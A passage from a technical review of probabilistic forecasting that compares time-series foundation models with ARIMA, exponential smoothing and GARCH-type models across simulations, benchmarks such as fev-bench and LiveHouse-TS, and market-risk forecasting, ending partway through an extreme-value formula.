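| Level with a sudden break | 86% | 99% | 99% |
| Logistic growth | 85% | 83% | 77% |
| Intermittent demand | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| AR(1) with GARCH errors | 81% | 76% | 83% |

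The level jumped by ten noise standard deviations about two-thirds of the way through the record. This break inflated the estimated variance, much as one large innovation does in an ARMA model, and made the classical models' intervals far too wide. TimesFM-3's intervals were about half as wide and still covered 83% to 89% of outcomes.

ARIMA's intervals covered 76% of outcomes on the GARCH process, only slightly less than the 77% to 78% they covered on the AR(1) and ARMA(1,1) processes, whose variance was constant. Most of the shortfall on the GARCH process therefore comes from something other than assuming constant variance, such as having to estimate the parameters and orders. Average coverage is also a poor test of how well a model handles changing variance.

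In the intermittent demand data, about 70% of the values were zero and the rest were small whole numbers, independent over time. TimesFM-3 had a MASE at least 22% lower than the best general-purpose classical method, but forecasting zero every time gave an even lower MASE. MASE is lowest for forecasts near the median, which here is close to zero, so a shop that stocked according to those forecasts would keep running out.

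The pinball loss, averaged over nine quantiles, is a fairer measure:

| Forecast | Pinball loss across the four lengths |
|---|---|
| Quantiles of past demand | 0.282–0.314 |
| iETS, a parametric model for intermittent demand | 0.283–0.306 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.288–0.325 |
| ARIMA | 0.341–0.380 |

ARIMA did worst because its normal distribution gives positive probability to negative demand. A suitable parametric form did as well as the quantiles of past demand, but not clearly better. Past quantiles are at an advantage when demand is independent over time, and they would do less well if high or low demand tended to persist from one period to the next.

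### Forecasts up to 48 steps ahead

Ebrahim and colleagues then regenerated the nine processes with a horizon of 48 steps. TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 79% over the first 12 steps to 76% over steps 25 to 48, and ARIMA's fell from 76% to 72%. Exponential smoothing's coverage stayed at about 78%.

TimesFM-3 also lost its advantage in the worst cases. Over steps 25 to 48, excluding logistic growth, its worst ratio was 1.80 and ARIMA's was 1.41. On logistic series that had already levelled off near 200, its average forecast fell to 128 by the last step. Two other foundation models also forecast a decline. Over all 48 steps, the MASE was 8.37 for TimesFM-3, 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value.

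### Checks on real series

TimesFM-3 and ARIMA performed more similarly on real series than on the seasonal simulations. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, evaluated at up to three dates each, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.914 and ARIMA had 0.923, which is not a significant difference. TimesFM-3's 80% intervals covered 76.5% of outcomes.

Ebrahim and colleagues also shortened the histories for the competition's official test period. With only the last 24 observations, TimesFM-3 scored 1.046 and ARIMA scored 1.175. With the full history, usually more than 200 months, they scored 0.929 and 0.939. TimesFM-3's advantage on short records thus also appeared in real data, although its training data may have included some of these series. On the official test, TimesFM-3 was level with the entries that had ranked fifth to seventh and behind the best four.

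On 101 monthly US economic series from the FRED-MD database, ARIMA had the lowest mean MASE, 0.540, compared with 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant. The outcomes ran from January 2025 to June 2026, later than TimesFM-3's documented training data. TimesFM-3 extended recent movements too far on a few series, such as interest rates after the 2024 cuts, and this raised its average. The two models had almost the same pinball loss. ARIMA's 80% intervals covered 91% of outcomes, and TimesFM-3's covered 84%.

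The simulations are a weak guide to which method suits a particular real series. Ebrahim and colleagues matched each M4 series with the ten most similar simulated ones and used those to predict how TimesFM-3 would compare with ARIMA on it. The correlation between predicted and actual results was only 0.06. They also defined the worst-case ratios after seeing the results. TimesFM-3's training data included artificial series that may resemble some of the nine processes, and its licence forbids commercial use.

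## Which methods give better probabilistic forecasts on large collections of real series?

On the main benchmarks of 2025 and 2026, the leading foundation models have much lower average quantile losses than automatic ARIMA or exponential smoothing. Their advantage is largest on data sampled hourly or more often with strong daily or weekly cycles, and small or absent on many monthly and quarterly series and on exchange rates. Most of these averages barely measure accuracy at extreme quantiles, and some of the same models give intervals that are far too narrow at long horizons.

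### The M4 and M5 competitions

The M4 competition of 2018 covered 100,000 series, about 95% of them yearly, quarterly or monthly. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compares 61 methods. Entrants could submit 95% intervals as well as point forecasts, and the organisers scored each interval by its width plus a penalty if the actual value fell outside it.

Slawek Smyl of Uber won the M4 competition by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network trained across many series. The runners-up averaged the forecasts of classical methods, using weights chosen by a machine-learning model that was also trained across many series. Both entries' 95% intervals contained about 94% to 96% of outcomes, whereas Gardner's normal intervals had contained only 78% in the first M competition. Smyl's intervals also scored better than those of the ARIMA and exponential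 smoothing benchmarks.

The M5 uncertainty competition of 2020 used 42,840 series of daily Walmart sales. Of these, 30,490 tracked individual products in individual stores, and the rest were totals by store, state and product group. Entrants forecast nine quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%, which the organisers scored with a scaled pinball loss. The leading entries, mostly decision-tree ensembles and neural networks trained on many series together, beat the ARIMA and exponential smoothing benchmarks.

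### Results on fev-bench

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, compare 21 methods on 100 forecasting tasks from energy, retail, cloud computing, economics and other fields. For each task they compute the pinball loss at the nine levels from 10% to 90% and divide it by the in-sample error of a seasonal naive forecast, much as MASE does for point forecasts. They then compare each method with the seasonal naive forecast itself:

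skill = 1 − geometric mean over tasks of (method's loss / seasonal naive's loss)

A skill of 40% means that the method's loss is typically 40% lower than the seasonal naive's. The win rate is the chance that a method has a lower loss than another randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen task.

| Method | Skill, quantile loss | Skill, MASE | Win rate, quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 47.3% | 35.5% | 91.4% |
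| TiRex (NX-AI) | 42.6% | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (Google) | 42.2% | 30.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepAR, trained on each task | 29.1% | 17.5% | 44.2% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 21.3% | 11.6% | 41.4% |
| Ensemble of classical methods | 20.7% | 16.4% | 45.5% |
| Automatic Theta | 5.5% | 11.0% | 27.9% |
| Seasonal naive | 0% | 0% | 19.6% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | −26.8% | 2.3% | 33.0% |

The ensemble combines ARIMA, exponential smoothing and related methods. Chronos-2's quantile loss is about 33% lower than automatic ARIMA's and its MASE is about 27% lower, so its advantage is somewhat larger for the whole distribution than for the point forecast.

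Exponential smoothing's point forecasts were slightly better than the seasonal naive's and its win rate was higher, but its quantile skill was strongly negative. A few distributions that were far too wide or misplaced could explain the whole deficit, because a few tasks can greatly affect the average. Shchur and colleagues cap the ratio of losses on any one task at 100. If a method reached that cap on five tasks and equalled the seasonal naive on the other 95, its skill would be −26%.

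Newer models have since overtaken most of these. *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) reported that TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0 took the top five places among 29 methods. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth, although it is a general model for tables with no training specific to time series. It treats forecasting as a regression on calendar and seasonal features.

Amazon researchers built both fev-bench and Chronos-2, which might raise doubts about the ranking. But *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chronos-2 also led on GIFT-Eval, which Salesforce created, and on TIME, a 2026 benchmark of 50 data sets. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 came next on all three benchmarks.

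### GIFT-Eval and the leading group

*GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) draws 97 combinations of data set, frequency and horizon from 23 data sets and reserves the last 10% of each data set for testing. The comparison by Lin and colleagues described earlier included no pretrained models, but automatic ARIMA still ranked well behind the best neural network.

Differences among the leading foundation models are much smaller. In *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) trained a standard transformer on public and artificial data. Its average CRPS on GIFT-Eval was statistically indistinguishable from those of Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1. In their experiments, more varied training data helped more than a larger network. A small lead on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a particular architecture is better. They did not include ARIMA or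 exponential smoothing, so their results add no evidence on the gap between foundation models and classical methods.

### Were the classical baselines good enough?

Critics object that the classical models in such comparisons often run with default settings or without information that other methods receive. Fev-bench is open to this objection in three ways.

Shchur and colleagues gave the classical models only the last 1,000 observations and limited seasonal periods to 200 steps to save time. A thousand hourly observations cover about six weeks, which is too short to show an annual cycle. In five-minute data, a daily cycle lasts 288 steps, which exceeds the limit. Chronos-2 could use up to 8,192 observations and TimesFM-2.5 up to 16,000.

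Second, ARIMA exceeded the six-hour time limit on four tasks, where Shchur and colleagues gave it the seasonal naive forecast's score. If ARIMA had achieved Chronos-2's average skill on those four tasks, its overall skill would have risen only from 21% to about 23%.

Third, Chronos-2 could use covariates, such as weather forecasts or planned promotions, while the classical models were given only the series. Using covariates raised Chronos-2's skill from 40.9% to 47.0% on the 42 tasks where they change over time. But TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 did not use covariates and still had about twice ARIMA's skill overall, so covariates cannot explain most of the gap.

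An older experiment by Rangapuram and colleagues shows how much the choice of classical model can matter. It compared quantile losses on hourly solar power from 137 stations. Automatic ARIMA scored 1.161, almost twice the seasonal naive's 0.605. Another classical method, which removes the seasonal pattern and fits an autoregression to the rest, scored 0.527. DeepAR, a neural network, scored 0.426, which is 19% lower than the autoregressive method. Using ARIMA as the only classical baseline would have greatly exaggerated the advantage of neural networks.

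The mix of tasks also affects the size of the gap. By a count of the task lists, 46 of fev-bench's 100 tasks use hourly or faster data, and only 17 use monthly, quarterly or yearly data. When Shchur and colleagues gave each of six frequency groups equal weight, the classical ensemble's win rate rose from 45.5% to 52.7%, and Chronos-2's advantage over it in quantile loss shrank from 34% to 27%. The foundation models still held all the leading places.

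### Where classical models remain level

The classical models do best on low-frequency data. On GIFT-Eval's monthly data, Aksu and colleagues found that automatic ARIMA's CRPS was 0.766 times the seasonal naive's, only 4% worse than the 0.738 of the best method, an early version of TimesFM. On quarterly data, automatic Theta scored 0.797, 1% worse than the best foundation model's 0.788. These foundation models date from 2024, and newer ones may have widened the gap, but TimesFM-3 had no clear lead over ARIMA on the monthly M4 and US economic series described earlier.

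On daily exchange rates for eight currencies, Rangapuram and colleagues measured quantile losses of 0.007 for exponential smoothing, 0.008 for ARIMA and 0.009 for DeepAR, a neural network. The best point forecast for such a series is usually close to the latest value, so a network has little extra structure to learn. ARIMA also came close to DeepAR on hourly electricity use, with a loss of 0.059 against 0.056, so the frequency of the data alone does not determine the result.

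ARIMA did much worse on solar power and road traffic. Its loss on traffic was 0.268, against 0.117 for DeepAR. Solar output is zero at night and variable by day, but a standard ARIMA model assumes the same error variance at every hour. Its intervals therefore include impossible negative output at night and can be too narrow around midday. The zeros also rule out a direct log transformation. A network trained on many similar stations can learn how uncertainty changes over the day.

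### Overlap between training and test data

A foundation model may have seen a benchmark's series during pretraining. Shchur and colleagues distinguish training on the values to be forecast, which directly inflates the score, from training on the earlier part of a test series. Training on the earlier part does not reveal the answers, but the series is then no longer new to the model.

Training and test data can also overlap indirectly. Marcel Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, warn that networks may memorise the effects of worldwide shocks. Suppose a network is trained on French electricity demand from 2020 and then forecasts Spanish demand for the same months. Even without the Spanish series, its training data include the effect of a pandemic lockdown on demand. An ARIMA model fitted only to Spanish data up to the forecast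 date has no such information.

Fev-bench relies on developers to report any overlap between a model's training data and the benchmark's tasks. Moirai-2.0's developers reported overlap for 28% of tasks, TimesFM-2.5's for 10%, and Chronos-2's for none. Shchur and colleagues replace a model's score on an affected task with that of Chronos-Bolt, an older Amazon model. As a check, they left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks with reported overlap for any other model. The order of the remaining models did not change, and Chronos-2's skill fell only from 47.3% to 47.0%. This is good evidence that reported overlap does not explain the result, but it does not rule out effects from unreported overlap or shared shocks.

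Wen, Gifford and colleagues trained a second version of their transformer on data that overlapped 23 of GIFT-Eval's 97 test cases. This version had the best average CRPS of all the models they compared. Its training data was also larger and more varied than that of the version without overlap, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the overlap.

One remedy is to test on new data, as TIME does with data sets that earlier evaluations had not used. It ranks the leading models similarly, which suggests that familiarity with older benchmarks did not determine the earlier rankings. But the remedy is temporary, because later models can train on TIME too. Forecasting values that do not exist yet avoids the problem altogether.

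### A test on live data

LiveHouse-TS does this by collecting public data as they appear and scoring forecasts once the outcomes arrive. The published results cover June 2026 and ten data sets, including Bitcoin prices, air pollution, river flow, tides and Wikipedia page views. Wen, Zhou and colleagues ranked 12 methods on each data set and averaged the ranks:

| Method | Average rank, root mean squared error | Average rank, CRPS |
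|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 4.70 | 2.30 |
| Toto-1.0 | 10.70 | 2.95 |
| Sundial | 6.40 | 3.15 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 7.10 | 3.90 |
| TabPFN-TS | 5.80 | 4.70 |
| TiRex | 4.00 | 7.05 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 7.25 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.30 | 9.20 |
| Moving average | 7.75 | 9.35 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.00 | 9.45 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.00 |

The ranking by CRPS is almost the reverse of the ranking on static benchmarks. Wen, Zhou and colleagues conclude that static tests miss how models handle change, but the detailed results suggest that the reversal may have another cause. For Bitcoin, five foundation models had a CRPS between 0.008 and 0.018, while Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and all four classical methods scored between 0.099 and 0.136. Yet the two groups' point forecasts had similar percentage errors, about 1% to 2%. The same split occurs for river flow and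 for temperatures at San Francisco airport.

The two groups may have been tested on different periods, since LiveHouse-TS scores a model only on data released after it joins. At the airport, the standard deviation of the mean squared error across periods was between 25 and 28 for the seven methods in the second group, but below 4 for the other five. Even the seasonal naive forecast varied this much, which suggests that the cause was a few extreme periods rather than a fault in particular models. The weekly rankings also conflict with the overall table. Over four weeks, the lead in CRPS changed among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS.

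Comparisons within the second group are safer because its models appear to have been tested on the same periods. In that group, ARIMA had a lower CRPS than TimesFM-2.5 on six of the ten data sets, than TiRex on four and than Chronos-2 on three. ARIMA did worst on tides and on temperatures in Shanghai, which follow strong daily cycles. Its order was fixed in advance, so a seasonal model with an automatically selected order might have done better on those series.

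### Accurate forecasts with unreliable intervals

A low average loss does not guarantee good coverage at every horizon. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) compares six foundation models with a fixed-order ARIMA, two simpler baselines and PatchTST, a network trained for each task. The three test series are vehicle counts at a Romanian road junction, Polish electricity load and a fund that tracks the S&P 500.

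The foundation models' point forecasts were usually more accurate than ARIMA's. For electricity 12 hours ahead, the three best had errors of about 3.9%, compared with 14% for ARIMA. The gap is partly due to ARIMA's poor performance, since repeating the recent average gave an error of 13%. For the fund one day ahead, a random walk with drift had an error of 0.79%, slightly lower than TiRex's 0.80% and Chronos-2's 0.82%.

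To assess the intervals, Michael and colleagues measured the absolute difference between the share of outcomes outside the 80% intervals and the expected 20%. At a horizon of ten seconds, TimesFM and Moirai-2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated on the traffic counts. At 1,800 seconds, the results were:

| Model | Interval error | Implied coverage of 80% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.73 | 7% |
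| PatchTST | 0.70 | 10% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.56 | 24% |
| Toto | 0.07 | 73% or 87% |
| Chronos-2 and TiRex | below 0.06 | between 74% and 86% |

On the electricity data, TiRex's interval error stayed between 0.01 and 0.04, while Chronos-2's fell from 0.17 to 0.04 as its history lengthened from 120 to 624 hours. Sundial and PatchTST had errors of about 0.45, which implies their 80% intervals covered only about 35% of outcomes. On the fund data, Sundial and PatchTST both had errors above 0.50, while TiRex's was 0.01 with the longest history.

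Michael and colleagues attribute the failures to transformers that process data in patches. But Chronos-2 and TiRex also use patches, according to Shchur and colleagues, and both were well calibrated. Another possible cause is that some models reach long horizons by feeding their own forecasts back in as if they were observations. For a random walk, this would keep the stated variance at its one-step value. Ten steps ahead, the actual variance would be ten times that value, so an 80% interval would cover only 31% of outcomes. Models that forecast the whole horizon at once avoid this error.

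The evidence for the worst failures is thin. The traffic record lasts about two hours, which under the study's procedure gives only two test windows at the longest horizon. Michael and colleagues also report no interval errors for ARIMA, so the study cannot show whether classical intervals would have been better.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that five foundation models were better calibrated than the baselines and not systematically overconfident or underconfident. The two studies are compatible, because one model can fail severely at long horizons even if calibration is good across several models and data sets. In the simulations described earlier, TimesFM-3's coverage declined only slightly over 48 steps, so TimesFM's severe failure on traffic data is unlikely to be typical of newer models.

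### What the benchmarks leave out

Fev-bench's quantile loss uses nine levels from 10% to 90%, so it is a weak test of how well a model forecasts rare outcomes. Suppose the true distribution is a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, and a normal forecast has exactly the right 10% and 90% quantiles. Its average loss over the nine levels would be less than 0.1% worse than the true distribution's, but outcomes would fall below the normal forecast's 1% quantile 2.2% of the time. The M5 competition tested the tails much more directly because it included the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles. Scores for separate quantiles also don't test whether a forecast captures the dependence between successive days.

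Gaussian processes rarely appear in these comparisons. None of the 21 methods in fev-bench or the 12 in LiveHouse-TS is a Gaussian process, and Michael and colleagues did not test one. Computing time is one likely reason, since many of fev-bench's series have more than 10,000 observations. The main large-scale evidence therefore comes from researchers who added Gaussian processes themselves, as Lin and colleagues did on GIFT-Eval and Corani and colleagues on M1 and M3.

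Gaussian processes supply artificial training series for foundation models. Saha and Shmakov (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks*, draw 10% of their training series from a Gaussian process generator called KernelSynth. Wen, Gifford and colleagues used ten million series from the same generator. Their results were worst when they trained on those series alone, better with real data alone, and better still with both. A network can learn about trends and cycles from curves generated with simple kernels, but these curves lack much of the irregular noise and changing behaviour of real data.

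## Does anything forecast market risk better than GARCH?

Several methods do, but which ones depends on what is being forecast. For the variance of share returns, GARCH models that react more to falls than to rises beat the basic GARCH(1,1), and volatilities inferred from option prices have usually beaten GARCH forecasts. For the whole return distribution, GARCH with normal innovations forecasts less well than GARCH with skewed or heavy-tailed innovations, although tests still reject most of those versions. For rare losses, a well-supported approach keeps the GARCH variance and replaces the assumed tail of the distribution. Foundation models have at best a small lead in forecasting variance, and there is little evidence on how well they forecast tails.

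A forecaster can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. In the earlier example with Student-t innovations, a forecaster who knew the GARCH variance exactly but used normal quantiles had losses beyond the 0.1% VaR five times as often as expected.

### A contest among 330 variance models

Hansen and Lunde (2005), in *A forecast comparison of volatility models*, compared 330 ARCH-type models on the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar and on IBM shares. With so many models, the best would probably beat GARCH(1,1) by luck, so they tested whether the best model's lead was larger than luck would explain. For the exchange rate, they found no evidence that any model was better than GARCH(1,1). For IBM shares, GARCH(1,1) was clearly worse than models with a leverage effect, in which price falls raise the variance more than rises do.

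The IBM result depended on the data and the test. *A Comparison of Volatility Models* (Hansen and Lunde, 2001), the working version of the study, found no significant improvement on GARCH(1,1) for either series. The published version used new intraday data for IBM. It also found that an older test, the reality check, had too little power to separate good models from bad ones. Adding poor models to a comparison can make the reality check less likely to detect a better one, so a failure to beat GARCH on that test alone is weak evidence that none of the models is better.

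### Realized volatility

Nobody can observe the variance these models forecast, even afterwards. Early studies compared the forecasts with squared daily returns, which are correct on average but very noisy. If returns are normal, the squared return has a standard deviation 1.4 times the variance it estimates. In the earlier GARCH example, with α = 0.08 and β = 0.90, even a perfect forecast of the variance would explain only 14% of the variation in squared returns. Hansen and Lunde recount that such poor results led researchers to question the practical value of GARCH, until Torben Andersen and Bollerslev showed in 1998 that the problem was the noisy measure.

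Their solution was to use returns within the day. Realized variance is the sum of these squared returns:

RV(t) = r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²

Realized volatility is the square root of realized variance (RV). A trading session of six and a half hours has 78 five-minute returns. If the variance is constant over the session and the returns are normal, the error in RV has a standard deviation of 16% of the true variance. Sampling every second would reduce the error less than this calculation suggests, because prices bounce between buyers' and sellers' quotes, which inflates RV, so five-minute sampling is the usual compromise.

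Realized volatility can also be the input to a forecast. Fulvio Corsi's heterogeneous autoregressive (HAR) model, published in 2009, regresses tomorrow's volatility on its averages over the last day, week and month:

forecast = b₀ + b₁·(today) + b₂·(average of last 5 days) + b₃·(average of last 22 days)

HAR is an autoregression with 22 lags but only four coefficients. With b₁ = 0.4, b₂ = 0.3 and b₃ = 0.2, the latest day has a total weight of 0.47, each of the four days before it 0.07, and each of the 17 days before those 0.01. These declining weights let HAR approximate the slow decay of volatility's autocorrelations. Log-HAR applies the same regression to the logarithm of volatility.

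Studies usually score variance forecasts with the QLIKE loss. For a forecast variance s, it is

QLIKE = RV/s − log(RV/s) − 1

QLIKE is zero when the forecast equals the realized variance (RV). If RV is 1, a forecast of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.31 and a forecast of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.07, so QLIKE penalizes understating the variance more than overstating it by the same amount. Apart from a factor of two and terms that do not depend on the forecast, QLIKE is the log score of a normal distribution with mean zero. Its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true variance, and noise in RV does not change the expected ranking of forecasts as long as RV is right on average.

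### Foundation models against HAR

Brini (2026), in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models*, compared nine foundation models with eight econometric ones on 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. Brini re-estimated the econometric models every day on the latest 1,000 days and used the foundation models without any training on volatility data. The table shows each model's QLIKE loss divided by Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets:

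| Model | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 22 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers (TTM) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| ARMA on log volatility | 1.006 | 1.051 | 1.133 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Only TTM beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, by between 1.1% and 1.6%. It was also the smallest network, with fewer than a million parameters. Six of the nine foundation models did worse than Log-HAR at every horizon. An ordinary ARMA model of log volatility was within 1% of Log-HAR one day ahead.

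Even TTM's small lead came mostly from the average level of its forecasts rather than from following volatility more closely. Most of the models forecast volatility, and Brini squared their forecasts to get variance, which makes the variance forecasts too low. If volatility is equally likely to be 1% or 2%, its mean is 1.5, whose square is 2.25, but the mean variance is 2.5. Realized variance exceeded the squared forecasts by an average of 3% to 72%, depending on the model and horizon. After Brini adjusted the level of every model's forecasts, TTM no longer beat Log-HAR one or five days ahead, though it was still the most accurate at 22 days. For an investor who aims to keep volatility constant, the unadjusted lead was worth a few hundredths of a percentage point of wealth a year, before trading costs.

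A simple average of the TTM and Log-HAR forecasts matched the better of the two, because the models make different errors. Averaging them is safer than trying to pick the better model for each asset.

Brini scored only point forecasts, so the results do not show whether any of these models gives the right probability of a large loss. The study also tested neither plain GARCH nor Realized GARCH, which adds intraday measures to the GARCH equations. HAR should have an advantage over plain GARCH because it starts from a much more precise measure of today's variance than a squared daily return, but the study did not measure that advantage.

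*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison with a GARCH-like rule, in a preregistered test on futures for two US share indices. Five minutes ahead, Moirai-2.0's QLIKE was 2% to 3% lower than HAR's, which met the preregistered success criterion. But the input to Moirai-2.0 included an exponentially weighted average of past data, and that average alone did better. Moirai-2.0's loss was 1.6% higher than the average's on one contract and 1.4% higher on the other, and both differences were significant. Applied to squared returns, such an average is the exponential-smoothing version of GARCH described earlier. On the final hold-out data, no foundation model beat HAR at any horizon.

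### Gaussian process volatility models

A Gaussian process can forecast volatility when fitted to the size of returns. In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting Financial Volatility with Gaussian Process Envelopes*, Rizvi, Roberts and colleagues (2017) note that a stationary Gaussian process fitted to the returns themselves gives an almost constant variance, as its formula implies, so they instead model the logarithm of absolute or squared returns. One version uses only the local peaks and fits separate curves to gains and losses.

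Rizvi and colleagues report that, on half-hourly returns for four currency pairs from 2003 to 2005, Gaussian processes had mean squared errors 45% to 50% lower than GARCH's. This is weak evidence. Each model started with only 100 training observations, about two days of data, which is far too few to estimate a GARCH model well. For the euro against the Swiss franc, the best Gaussian process reduced the squared error in variance by only 15%, from 6.24 to 5.33. Some of the other measures compared volatility forecasts with absolute returns. If returns are normally distributed, the average absolute return is only about 80% of the volatility, so a perfect GARCH forecast would look too high. Rizvi and colleagues also didn't test whether the forecasts gave the right probabilities of large losses.

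### When a break looks like persistence

A permanent change in variance can make a GARCH model greatly overstate how long the effect of a shock lasts. Suppose the daily variance is 1 for 500 days and 4 for the next 500, and returns are otherwise independent and normal. A large return has no effect on the next day's variance. But squared returns average 1 in the first half and 4 in the second, so they are autocorrelated over the whole record. The autocorrelation is about 0.12 at a lag of one day and still about 0.08 at 100 days.

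In a GARCH(1,1), these autocorrelations shrink by a factor of α + β at each lag. To match such a slow decline, α + β would have to be about 0.996, so half the effect of a shock would remain after about 190 days. The fitted model's forecasts would then stay higher for months after a single 5% fall that had no lasting effect.

Long-range forecasts would also be wrong in the other direction, this time too low. If the fitted long-run variance is the average of 2.5, the forecast falls from today's 4 towards that level, reaching about 3.1 after 250 days, although the true variance is still 4. High persistence does help short-range forecasts, because it keeps them near the new level after a break.

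Using a shorter record reduces the problem, and Ardia, Kolly and Trottier (2017), in *The impact of parameter and model uncertainty on market risk predictions*, estimated their models on the latest 750 days for this reason. However, a shorter record makes the estimates less precise. A forecaster can also let the long-run variance change slowly, as component GARCH models do. If such a model forecasts better, the cause could be true long memory or occasional breaks.

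### Forecasting the whole distribution

Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecast Models*, combined eight GARCH-type variance equations with ten innovation distributions. They used the 80 resulting models to make 1,700 daily forecasts for the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices, from 1996 to 2003. The table gives the average log score, where lower is better:

| Model | S&P 500 | NASDAQ |
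|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal | 1.644 | 2.030 |
| GARCH, Student-t | 1.629 | 2.022 |
| EGARCH, normal | 1.613 | 2.017 |
| EGARCH, Student-t | 1.607 | 2.013 |
| Best of the 80 | 1.603 | 2.008 |

On both indices, letting falls and rises affect the variance differently improved the score more than replacing the normal distribution with a Student-t. The best models did both and allowed skewed innovations. After adjusting for the search over 79 alternative models, the evidence against normal GARCH was strong for the S&P 500, with a p-value of 0.007. It was only moderate for the NASDAQ, with p-values of 0.097 and 0.145 from two versions of the test.

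Bao and colleagues also tested all 80 models with the probability integral transform, and rejected every one on both indices at the 5% level, including those with the best scores. With 1,700 outcomes, such a test can detect errors too small to matter for many decisions. De Raaij and Raunig (2005), in *Evaluating density forecasts from models of stock market returns*, reached a similar conclusion for German, Austrian and US share indices. GARCH with Student-t innovations did well on the data used for fitting, but no model they tested gave fully acceptable forecasts on new data.

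Papers on newer models sometimes report much larger gains. In *Neural Lévy SDE for State-Dependent Risk and Density Forecasting* (2025), GARCH's average log score was 32% worse than that of the best existing method, but its CRPS was only 0.3% worse. The 32% depends on the units, because measuring returns in percent instead of decimals would change every log score by 4.6. The absolute difference in log score is about 0.8 a day, about 20 times the gap between normal GARCH and the best model for the S&P 500 in the table above. Such a large difference with almost equal CRPS suggests that the result came from a few extreme days or a poorly fitted GARCH model.

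### Distributions from option prices

Option prices can reflect news that past returns do not. A put option pays out if the index ends below a set level, so its price depends on how likely investors think such a fall is. The prices of puts set at many different levels therefore imply a probability distribution for the index. But investors pay extra for protection against a crash, so this distribution tends to overstate the probability of large losses.

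Crisóstomo and Couso (2017), in *Financial density forecasts*, cite a review by Ser-Huang Poon and Clive Granger in which option-implied volatility beat GARCH in 17 of 18 studies. Their own test covers whole distributions. They made 254 monthly forecasts of Spain's IBEX 35 index between 1995 and 2016, using option prices or up to five years of past returns. The table shows the total log score relative to a simple constant-variance forecast (higher is better), an average error based on the CRPS, and whether the method passed all three tests of calibration:

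| Method | Log score gain | Error | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance Gamma, from options | 31.3 | 3.45% | Yes |
| GJR with filtered historical simulation | 28.7 | 3.48% | Yes |
| GARCH, normal | 26.3 | 3.48% | Yes |
| Bates, from options | 24.0 | 3.46% | Yes |
| Lognormal, from options | 21.5 | 3.48% | No |
| GARCH, Student-t | 19.4 | 3.55% | No |
| Constant variance, five years of returns | 7.3 | 3.52% | No |

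The Variance Gamma model, which allows many small price jumps and a few large ones, had the best scores, but it beat GJR by a total of only 2.5 over 21 years. If the monthly difference in log score had a standard deviation of 0.3, chance alone would produce a total difference of about 5 in either direction. Crisóstomo and Couso consider GJR with filtered historical simulation the most consistent across the whole distribution.

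The poor result for Student-t innovations is surprising because this version used the same variance equation as the normal one. After conversion to normal scores, its outcomes had a variance of 0.66 instead of 1, so its forecast distributions were much too wide. The Student-t draws may not have been scaled to unit variance. With six degrees of freedom, unscaled draws would inflate the variance by 50%, which is enough to explain the result.

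### Modelling the tail

Banks have long used historical simulation, which takes the VaR from a quantile of recent returns. It doesn't assume a particular distribution, but it responds slowly when volatility rises. According to the lecture notes *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), this delay produces long runs of daily exceptions.

Filtered historical simulation solves this by taking the quantile of standardised residuals. The forecaster fits a GARCH model, divides each past innovation by its estimated volatility, and multiplies the 1% quantile of the results by tomorrow's forecast volatility. If that quantile is −2.6 and the forecast volatility is 1.71%, as in the example after the 5% fall, the VaR is 4.4%. To forecast several days ahead, the forecaster draws from these residuals in the simulation described earlier. The variance still depends on the GARCH equation, but the shape of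 the innovation distribution comes from the data.

With 1,000 residuals, the 0.1% quantile depends on the one or two worst days. Extreme value theory offers a way to go further. For a wide class of distributions, losses beyond a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If N of n residual losses exceed u, the loss with exceedance probability p is

u + (b/ξ)·[(p·n/N)^(−ξ) − 1]

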